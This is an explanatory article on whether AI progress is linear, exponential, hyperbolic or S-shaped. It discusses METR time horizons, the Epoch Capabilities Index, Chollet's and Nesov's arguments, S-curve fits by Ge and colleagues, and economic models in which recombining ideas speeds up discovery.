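# Linear and non-linear timelines for AI progress, and whether research networks speed up breakthroughs

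## What linear and non-linear mean in a forecast of AI progress

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. The milestone may be fairly modest, such as a system that can do a software job that takes a human engineer a month, or as large as a machine that can do nearly all paid work. Many forecasters pick a measure of AI capability, look at how it has changed, and extend the trend until it reaches the milestone. The date then depends heavily on whether they assume that progress will keep its pace, speed up or slow down.

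Much of the disagreement about that assumption concerns research itself. New results in AI come from research networks, made up of people, laboratories and, lately, AI agents that read and reuse one another's work. Some forecasters expect these networks to keep speeding up because each new idea can be combined with others (recombination). Others think hard problems take a long time however many people or machines work on them. Both sides are arguing against a "steady pace", which in ordinary speech means the same amount of progress each year but in AI forecasting nearly always means the same multiple each year.

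### Four curves

Let H be a measured quantity, such as the length of task that an AI system can complete, and let t be time. Most forecasts assume one of four shapes for the curve of H against t.

| Shape | Formula | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | H = H₀ + a·t | H/a, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last |
| Exponential | H = H₀ · 2^(t/D) | D, always |
| Hyperbolic | H = C/(T − t) | (T − t)/2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last |
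| S-shaped (logistic) | H = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | about 0.69/r at first, then longer; none once H reaches K/2 |

Under linear growth, the quantity gains a fixed amount, a, each year. A task length that starts at one hour and grows by one hour a year doubles in the first year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Under exponential growth, the doubling time, D, is constant.

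The formula for hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, T. Forecasters who use the curve expect it to hold for a while and then break down before T. The assumption is still startling, because all the remaining doublings fit into the time that the last one took. In a milder version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the current doubling takes four months, the infinite series ends after 40 months. Forecasters often call any growth with shrinking doubling times superexponential.

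The S-shaped curve has a ceiling, K, and a midpoint, m, where growth starts to slow (the inflection point). At the midpoint, H is half of K, so it can never double again. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies H by the same factor, the exponential curve is a straight line, because log H = log H₀ + (log 2/D)·t. The linear curve gets less steep over time, the hyperbolic one bends upward and the S-shaped one levels off. "Linear progress" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster names the scale, and a forecaster who "just extends the straight line" is normally extending an exponential.

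### The time horizon

Most of this argument now depends on a measure produced by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the problem METR set out to solve. Models soon score close to full marks on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), someone writes a harder one, and nobody can join the scores from the two into one trend line. METR got round this by grading tasks according to how long they take people, so any task can go on the same scale.

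A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, METR pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where no reliable time exists, an expert's estimate has to do. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

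P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, not the calendar date, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the human time at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success, because the bracket is zero when t equals h. The same fit gives an 80% horizon of h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

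A January note for METR (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, describes the time horizon in terms of serial human labour. People often misread it as how long a model can work on its own, but AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

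The tasks are also tidy. METR rated their "messiness" on a 16-point scale, and Second Thoughts notes that they averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. This makes it harder to infer the pace of scientific discovery from this chart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It has no anchor in human time. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it stitches 41 benchmarks into one score per model, using the models that have taken more than one test to work out which tests are harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, a close relative of METR's:

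expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model needs about 35 extra ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on the coding benchmark WeirdML, but only about 13 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores. It then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and 150 to GPT-5. These two values and the zero point are arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

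In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling about every 130 days. Progress by much the same models over the same period is therefore linear when measured by ECI and exponential when measured by time horizon.

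### No natural units

A serious objection to calling AI progress linear or non-linear is that capability has no natural units, so its growth has no natural shape. A bridge's length can be measured in metres, and an extra metre is the same amount wherever one starts, but skill at writing software has no such unit. Test results can rank models, but they don't determine the shape of the curve, because stretching the vertical axis can change the curvature without changing the ranking. With the right stretching, any curve that keeps rising becomes a straight line.

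Epoch AI says that equal gains on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should, in theory, be equally impressive, so a rise from 100 to 110 should match one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The equal spacing comes from the logistic formula Epoch chose to turn test scores into capability. A differently shaped formula would space the same models somewhat differently, and there is no measurement outside the tests that would show which formula is right.

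With time horizons, one can at least check part of the claim. METR's fit assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relation from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. Their method also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, on all twelve scores they computed.

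This problem affects only part of the task suite, however. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's underlying ability directly, leaving human time out of the vertical axis, the rescaled points fell almost exactly on METR's. Over the whole suite, then, the logarithm of the horizon is a fair stand-in for ability at these tasks. It is unknown whether this would hold for tasks that take a week or a month, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should.

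The objection defeats a statement that names no measure, such as "AI capability is growing exponentially". It matters less for a dated forecast about a stated measure, because redrawing the axis doesn't change the day on which AI reaches a 100-hour horizon. But the predicted date does depend on which scale the forecaster uses to extend the trend in a straight line.

### One forecast, worked through

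In its January table, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, on 24 November 2025. A forecaster with only those two points might have wanted to estimate the horizon of a model due 73 days after that, on 5 February 2026.

A straight line through the raw minutes rises by 260 minutes in 273 days, or about 0.95 minutes a day. Another 73 days adds 70 minutes, for a prediction of 390 minutes, or about 6.5 hours. The exponential grows by a factor of 5.33 in 273 days, so it doubles every 113 days. Another 73 days multiplies 320 minutes by 1.56, for a prediction of about 500 minutes, or 8.3 hours. Two points are not enough to determine a hyperbola or an S-curve, because in practice each has an extra parameter (how fast the doubling time shrinks for the hyperbola, and the ceiling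 for the S-curve).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on that day, and METR measured it at 11 hours 59 minutes.

Both guesses were too low, and the linear one was much worse. Taken at face value, the result means the doubling time fell from nearly four months to about two, which is the kind of drop a hyperbolic curve produces. Opus 4.6 was also above trend on the ECI. A line through the same two earlier models gives a score of about 152, while Epoch AI estimates 155, with a 90% interval from 153.3 to 156.6. Within weeks of making her January predictions for AI software engineering in 2026, a forecaster now at METR found them much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence.

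Three points are very weak evidence for a curve, though, and these three are not strictly comparable. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow and inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The 11 h 59 min figure dates from after the correction, and the January table from before it. Adjusting for this difference would still leave the forecasts too low. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the exponential would predict only about 6.3 hours.

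Sampling error is a bigger problem. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and its estimate for Opus 4.6, 719 minutes, falls within that range. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the trend is clear over several years but can't be distinguished from noise over shorter periods. A few tasks can also change the result a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 431 minutes, between the linear and exponential predictions. Most other models moved by 5–10%. Almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from a handful of optimisation problems that it is especially good at, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

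### Where the disagreement lies

Very few AI forecasters now extend a raw quantity in a straight line, and the example suggests why. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and the milestone is a working month of 160 hours, the linear rate above, under six hours a year, puts the milestone about 25 years away. A doubling every 113 days puts it 14 months away. METR's data for 2019 to 2025 fit an exponential far better than a straight line, and forecasters now disagree about how the line on the logarithmic chart will continue.

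A forecast depends partly on which slope it extends. In the METR table the doubling time is 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Getting from the 12-hour mark to the 160-hour milestone would take two years at the slowest of these rates and 11 months at the fastest. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, treats the recent slope as probably temporary. Its best guess is a return towards the older slope in 2026 or 2027, once it is no longer so cheap for companies to multiply the computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also allows that progress might instead become superexponential if AI tools speed up research inside the companies that build them.

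Others read the trend as an S-curve that is levelling off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, and the newest model in the data had a horizon of a little under three hours, so the fit implied that horizons would never climb much above six hours. Opus 4.6 went well past that, though the paper had presented the fit as an alternative reading of the data, not as a forecast.

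Ge and colleagues' more durable point is that a straight line on a logarithmic scale might combine several techniques, each of which takes off and then levels out. They prove that if capability is the product of such techniques, it can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one is exhausted. In their account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and trained reasoning then took over. On this view, a forecaster who extends the line is assuming, knowingly or not, that researchers will keep finding the next technique in time.

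The first of three positions on that bet is that the logarithmic line will stay roughly straight, as it has through several changes of technique. The second is that it will bend upward, because research networks that recombine their results and increasingly include AI as a researcher find new techniques at a rising rate. The third is that it will flatten, or continue without reaching the milestones people care about, because hard problems take a long time however much effort goes into them.

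## The case for extending a straight line

The simplest argument for expecting steady AI progress is that scientific progress has been steady before. On this view, science has produced about the same amount of important knowledge each year for well over a century, even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially and their tools have improved. Adding AI researchers to AI research would then keep progress steady too.

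### Chollet's argument from the history of science

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has argued that scientific progress is linear since at least *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He says the number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold per 50 years in the twentieth century. Papers and patents also grew exponentially, and computers became about a million times faster after 1960. Despite this growth, he argues, nobody understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and the progress of those 50 years may even have been slightly smaller than that of the 50 before. People who call scientific progress exponential usually count papers or patents, which Chollet thinks only show how many people work in science.

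In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a later podcast interview, Chollet argues that science already feeds back into itself. It produced computers and then the internet, which lets scientists exchange papers and ideas much faster. Yet he still sees a flat rate of significant discovery in physics, biology and medicine, which means total progress grows in a straight line.

He attributes this to friction. The first people in a field take the easy, important results, and the next generation has to work harder for smaller ones. The average paper therefore matters less as the number of papers grows, and the two trends roughly cancel. Newcomers also have more to learn before they can contribute, researchers spend more effort keeping up with each other, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment.

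Chollet illustrated the falling returns with a small simulation. A field holds 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort, and each picks the set of remaining discoveries with the highest total impact that requires no more than those 100 points. On average, the first researcher collects 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

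He then considered an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery speeds up the next, but each is also smaller than the last by a constant factor f, so the nth adds K/fⁿ. Those terms add up to at most K/(f − 1), however long the AI works. The speed-up therefore levels off while the discoveries keep shrinking, and progress dies away. To keep a steady pace, the AI needs its resources to grow by a factor of about f with each discovery. In a 2017 essay, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he made the slightly weaker claim that self-improving systems tend to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement".

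The simulation assumes much of its conclusion. Chollet used uniform random numbers because he had no data, and a finite pool of discoveries is bound to run down. He concedes that with an infinite pool, progress would be proportional to effort. New paradigms do open new pools, as the transistor did, but he assumes that the pool of paradigms is finite too. For progress to be linear, resources must also happen to grow at just the rate at which discoveries get harder. In the interview, he explains this by saying that scientists expect linear progress and that spending adjusts to deliver it. That may be true, but he offers no evidence for it, and he calls the whole argument an intuition.

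### How Chollet judges significance

The argument depends on output having been linear, but there is no agreed way to measure a discovery's significance. In 2012 Chollet relied on his own impression. He now points to a survey described in Collison and Nielsen's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). Scientists in the survey compared pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own fields. A physicist might have to choose between giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize) and the Compton effect (1927 prize), as Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder*. Each decade's score is the probability that a discovery from that decade wins such a comparison.

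This is much better evidence than one person's impression. If prizewinning discoveries had become exponentially more important, recent ones should have won nearly every comparison, but Chollet reads the results as showing a flat trend.

But the survey can't show how the internet affected science. Its graph stops at the end of the 1980s, before the web, because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel prize when Collison and Nielsen wrote. They think this shortage may be a sign of slower progress. It could also mean that scientists wait longer for the prize. Clancy reports that before the 1970s about 90% of awards went to papers from the previous 20 years, but by 2015 the share was closer to 50%.

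The survey also measures the wrong quantity, because it compares individual discoveries and Chollet's claim is about their total. The Nobel committees give a limited number of prizes each year, so comparing winners can show whether the best discoveries have become more important, but not whether there are more discoveries of that quality.

A critic in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people perceive many quantities on a logarithmic scale, so exponential gains would feel linear. In that case, Chollet's straight line and someone else's exponential could describe the same history, much as the ECI and the time horizon do for AI. Chollet's argument would then support only the weaker claim that a vast increase in scientific effort set off no obvious explosion.

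### Progress as the logarithm of resources

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, derives a steady pace of progress from the scaling laws, so he doesn't have to judge significance. These laws are the measured relations between a model's performance and the resources that went into it. Each tenfold increase in computing power (compute) brings roughly the same gain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

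Let C be capability, R resources and g the factor by which resources grow each year. Then:

C = k·log R

R = R₀·gᵗ, so C = k·log R₀ + (k·log g)·t

If capability is k times the logarithm of resources, and resources grow by a constant factor g each year, capability rises in a straight line, by k·log g a year. This holds for any constant g, so Chollet's coincidence is no longer necessary. If g falls, the line gets shallower, but it goes flat only if resources stop growing.

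Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on some capability scale, and a milestone is 21 points away. If compute grows 5x a year, capability rises 7 points a year (10 × log₁₀ 5) and reaches the milestone in three years. At 2x a year, capability rises 3 points a year and takes seven years. If growth drops from 5x to 2x after two years, the last 7 points take another 2.3 years, and the milestone arrives about 16 months later than it would have at 5x.

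The same algebra works for time horizons if C is the logarithm of the horizon. A constant g then gives a constant doubling time, and a drop from 5x to 2x lengthens a four-month doubling time to a little over nine months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes essentially this assumption. It multiplies the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth at OpenAI by the compute growth implied by the company's spending forecasts to 2030. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens during the slowdown.

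Nesov's own numbers in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) imply a sharper slowdown. The compute of the largest training systems grows 3.55x a year, mostly because companies spend more. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought companies probably couldn't pay unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending levels off, compute grows only because computation gets cheaper, at about 1.4x a year, which is 3.7 times slower on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would take until about 2050. One commenter expected 1.56x a year, which would make growth 2.8 times slower. Another expected that if compute growth dropped sharply by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

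A later post, Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), projects a gentler slowdown. It measures effective compute, which includes some improvements in model design. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from 2028 to 2031 is about two-thirds as large as the gain from 2026 to 2028. Since the later gain is also spread over three years instead of two, the yearly pace falls by a bit more than half.

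The weak point is that the algebra holds k fixed. A better training method gets more capability out of the same compute, and Nesov himself warns that such advances can come suddenly. AI might also start to do the research. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a machine that improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time T grows like T·log T, barely faster than a straight line. So feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, but this result assumes very steeply diminishing returns.

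### Limits around 2030

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expected the inputs to AI progress to keep growing at their current rates until 2028 and to hit limits by about 2032. Scaling up tenfold from the training systems planned for 2028 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. AI chips were on course to use 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times more of them but would struggle to produce 50 times more. The research workforce can't keep multiplying either, since OpenAI had already grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

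Todd concluded that either AI reaches roughly human level at most cognitive work by around 2030, or progress slows significantly. He gave the two outcomes about equal odds, though his estimate varied from day to day between 30% and 80%. On this view, the yearly chance of reaching the milestone is high for the next few years and then drops, because each year adds less progress once the limits take effect.

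The slowdown may also be gradual. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in a company's compute from 2025 adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about half a year, but building a large data centre takes one to three years, and a new chip factory takes four or five. A trillion-dollar cluster that the trend would deliver around 2030 would therefore arrive around 2035. Epoch AI calls this a best guess, and companies can sometimes beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

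Neither of Todd's outcomes has progress continuing in a straight line through the 2030s. His date is also less certain than it looks, because the spending limit depends on revenue, which depends on how useful AI has become by then.

### The S-curve fits

Ge and colleagues went further and looked for the slowdown in METR's data. Besides the single S-curve that Claude Opus 4.6 outran, they fitted a second curve, which splits a model's horizon h into two parts:

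h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is the contribution of the base model and r is the contribution of trained reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Both b and r are S-curves, with fitted midpoints of 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

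The single S-curve has a far lower mean squared error (27) than METR's exponential (340) or the two-part model (204). But the comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues also had only 15 AI models and tested each curve on the same points used to fit it. They acknowledge all of this. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but still says it does not offer a rigorous forecast.

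The two-part curve has also fit later models poorly. It was supposed to track METR's exponential through the first half of 2026, and that exponential was too low. Doubling every seven months from just under three hours in November 2025 gives less than four hours in early February, when Opus 4.6 came out. METR's measurement was well above that, with or without the public tasks, though METR used a newer version of its suite.

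The plateau is harder to check, because METR's suite has few tasks long enough to show it. The ECI was still rising at its usual pace in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, but two months is too short to rule out a plateau.

The theorem behind the model also implies that growth should slow. If k techniques take off at equal intervals α, capability in the middle period grows roughly like exp(−(α/2)(k − t/α)²). The growth rate is then k − t/α, which drops by one each time a technique runs out, so the line on a logarithmic chart should bend steadily downwards. METR's doubling time has instead become shorter since 2024. A fixed stock of similar techniques can't explain that, so either reasoning was an unusually powerful technique or researchers kept adding new ones.

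### What a trend can't tell a forecaster

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, places Ge and colleagues' forecast among many that predicted a plateau too early. Official forecasters predicted year after year that solar installation was about to level off, and it kept growing. UN demographers made the same mistake about falling birth rates. Some trends do follow an S-curve. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But knowing that a curve must eventually flatten helps very little in predicting when.

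The post recommends Lindy's law to someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend. This is the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In the post's version, a trend that has run for t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s years. Counting from 2019, AI's current run has lasted seven years, so it has a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

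But the answer depends on which trend one counts. The steeper slope in METR's data goes back only to 2024. If that trend is two and a half years old, the same formula gives a 44% chance that it ends within two years. The rule also leaves out what forecasters know about data centres under construction and companies' spending plans. This information makes a straight line fairly safe for as long as those plans hold. Extending the line further assumes that funding will continue.

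## The case that recombining ideas makes progress accelerate

In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that people mistake exponential progress for steady progress. He called this the "intuitive linear view". People recall how much changed in the last ten years and expect about as much change in the next ten, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. Kurzweil believed the pace of technical progress was doubling every decade. If so, the ten decades of this century would bring 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, close to the 20,000 years he predicted.

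The charge of linear thinking is fair against someone who extends a raw quantity in a straight line. It doesn't answer Chollet, who understands exponential growth but denies that science has followed it. It also doesn't apply to most AI forecasters, who already assume a constant doubling time. Showing that they are too cautious as well requires a reason why the doubling time would shrink.

Recombination might be that reason. People can try combining each new idea with every existing one, so the number of possible next steps grows faster than the number of ideas.

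### Weitzman's model

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman turned this into a model. He compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay that explains the model, gives his other example, Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried combining thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus until one worked. Other inventors then used the finished bulb as a component in desk lamps and headlights.

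Let A be the number of ideas in a field. They form C(A) = A(A − 1)/2 pairs. The pairs that nobody has tried yet, H, are the ones that the latest ideas made possible:

H(t) = C(A(t)) − C(A(t − 1))

Researchers spend resources J on testing those pairs. Slides by Privileggi and Ramello, in *IPRs, Knowledge Production, and Endogenous Growth*, give Weitzman's equation for the number of useful new ideas:

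ΔA = H·π(J/H)

Here π is the chance that a pair turns out to be useful. It is zero if researchers spend nothing on the pair, and it rises with spending at a diminishing rate.

Suppose for now that researchers can test every pair of ideas, and that 1% of pairs are useful. A field with 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas (rounding down). The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untried, and these yield another 61. The table shows later rounds.

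| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | Useful new ideas | Stock multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 | 9.7 |
| 7 | 18,889 | 176,508,825 | 1,765,088 | 94 |

For the first three rounds, the stock of ideas grows 40–50% a round, which could be mistaken for ordinary exponential growth. By the seventh round, the new ideas outnumber all earlier ones by more than 90 to one. After that, each round takes the stock from A to about 0.005·A², which is faster than any exponential.

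However, the explosion depends on how many ideas the field starts with. Because researchers test every pair exactly once, the stock equals the original ideas plus 1% of the pairs tested so far. If the field starts with 40 ideas instead of 100, the stock stops growing at about 55. The threshold for an explosion is roughly 1/(2p) starting ideas, where p is the share of pairs that are useful, so here it is about 50. If p rises to 2%, the threshold drops to about 25, and growth from the same 40 ideas explodes. A field can therefore look stagnant for a long time and then take off because the share of useful pairs rose slightly.

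A long slow stretch followed by an explosion resembles the history of income per person over two thousand years. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2019 working paper by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman that explains the industrial revolution this way. In their version, people tinker at random with pairs, triples and larger groups of existing artefacts, and keep what works. Koppl and his coauthors argue that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere at some time. But income per person at the technological frontier has grown at a steady rate for the last hundred years, which the simple model does not allow for.

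### Weitzman's own limit

Weitzman's explanation for the century of steady growth, and the main theme of his paper, was that in the long run people are limited by their capacity to process potential ideas into something usable, rather than by the supply of those ideas.

The equation shows why. When the number of untried pairs H becomes enormous, the spending per pair, J/H, falls towards zero. For very small spending, π(J/H) is close to π′(0)·J/H, where π′(0) is the chance of success that the first bit of spending buys. Put that into the equation and H cancels:

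ΔA ≈ H·π′(0)·J/H = π′(0)·J

The number of new ideas now depends only on resources. If society spends a fixed share of its output on testing, and output grows in proportion to ideas, then ideas grow exponentially at a constant rate. The number of possible combinations still grows faster than this, but society lacks the resources to test them all.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* expresses the limit in dollars. If testing one pair costs $1 million, the entire US economic output of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. In the table above, the sixth round would cost about 8% of that output, which is affordable, but the seventh would cost more than eight times that output.

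So the best-known model of recombination ends in steady exponential growth, the same straight line on a logarithmic chart that most AI forecasters already draw. Growth keeps accelerating only if something else changes, such as ideas getting easier to combine as they accumulate. In that case growth can become explosive, and if ideas get harder to combine, it can stop altogether. Weitzman set out the conditions for each case but had no evidence on which one holds.

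### How AI could raise the limit

An AI system that predicts which pairs of ideas are worth testing would let researchers find many more useful combinations on the same budget. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) models this possibility. If the world's stock of knowledge is A, the model assumes that one researcher can reach only an amount A^φ, where φ is between 0 and 1. Each researcher's share of the total therefore shrinks as knowledge grows, which economists call the burden of knowledge.

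A researcher can combine any number of the ideas within reach, so the possible combinations number

Z = 2^(A^φ)

Their function for turning combinations into discoveries is

discoveries per researcher = β·(Z^θ − 1)/θ

β is a general productivity term. θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers can pick out good combinations from a growing mass of bad ones. When θ is zero, the formula becomes β·ln Z, and a researcher gains only a fixed amount each time the possibilities double. For the whole field, Agrawal and colleagues multiply by L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is at most 1, because people working separately sometimes make the same discovery.

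AI can raise both parameters. Search tools that find relevant papers raise φ, and tools that predict which molecules might make good drugs, such as Atomwise's, raise θ. The two increases strongly reinforce each other. As a made-up example, suppose the stock of knowledge is 100 ideas and better search raises φ from 0.5 to 0.6. Each researcher then reaches about 16 ideas instead of 10.

| Prediction (θ) | Discoveries with 10 ideas in reach | Discoveries with 16 ideas in reach |
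|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9β | 11β |
| 0.1 | 10β | 20β |
| 0.2 | 15β | 40β |

Better search alone raises the discovery rate by about 60%, and better prediction alone roughly doubles it. With both, it rises almost sixfold.

The long-run result depends on whether θ falls towards zero as knowledge grows. Agrawal and colleagues assume it does, because there are eventually too many combinations for any method to search. A better prediction tool then gives a long but temporary burst of discovery. Better search raises growth permanently because it raises φ, and the long-run growth rate is λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the population. With λ at 1 and n at 1% a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts growth from 2% to 2.5%. If θ instead stays above zero by even a small fixed amount, the growth rate eventually rises without bound.

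Agrawal and colleagues say they make the assumption partly because unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model. That reason is a modelling convenience, but they also argue from the number of possible combinations. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* calculates that 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office sorts technology into more than 150,000 subclasses. No computer could check more than a tiny fraction of those combinations. It is much less clear that it would need to, because a good predictor never looks at most of them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly said that sterile combinations hardly ever entered his mind.

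The model also gives a precise version of the claim that research networks speed up discovery. If two researchers each have access to ten different ideas and θ is 0.1, they make a total of 20β discoveries working apart and 30β as a team, because the team can combine all 20 ideas. If θ is zero, the team makes only as many discoveries as its members would have made apart. So in the model, connecting researchers speeds up discovery only if they can find useful combinations among the larger number available to them.

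The formula depends so heavily on the exponent that, with the same numbers, ten such researchers would make about a hundred times as many discoveries together as apart. No real laboratory has come close to that. People's knowledge also overlaps, and if the ten reach only 30 different ideas between them, they would make 70β discoveries together, fewer than the 100β they would make separately if none of their discoveries coincided. Agrawal and colleagues add terms for overlap within teams and for duplication between them, but they don't estimate any of these values from data, so experiments on connected groups are a better guide to the size of the effect.

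### Why the best combination improves slowly

In the argument so far, every combination is either useful or useless. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) lets quality vary and assumes that people use only the best combination they have found. A light bulb, for example, is valuable mainly because it gives better light than a candle, not because it adds a second source of light.

Jones models ideas as recipes. With N ingredients, each either in or out, there are K = 2^N possible recipes. Each recipe has a quality drawn at random from some distribution, and Z is now the quality of the best one. Let F̄(x) be the chance that a recipe is better than x. Jones proves that as K grows, K·F̄(Z) converges to a fixed distribution with mean 1. So after K recipes, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, just as the chance that today is the hottest of K days is 1/K if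 the climate is stable.

How fast the record rises therefore depends on how quickly F̄ falls, that is, on how rare very good recipes are. Take an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so F̄(x) = e^(−x). This is a thin-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. The expected best of K draws is then close to ln K + 0.58, and with K = 2^N:

expected best ≈ N·ln 2 + 0.58 ≈ 0.69·N + 0.58

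| Ingredients (N) | Recipes (2^N) | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 14.4 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 21.4 |

Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes but raises the expected best by only 0.69. A recipe that is 0.69 better is half as common, because e^(−0.69) is about one half, so finding one takes about twice as many draws. With a normal distribution, which has an even thinner tail, the best rises roughly with the square root of the number of ingredients, so each ingredient adds less than the one before.

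This greatly weakens the counting argument. The best of a billion combinations is only about three times as good as the best of a thousand. A field that adds ingredients at a steady rate makes linear progress, even though the number of possible combinations keeps doubling.

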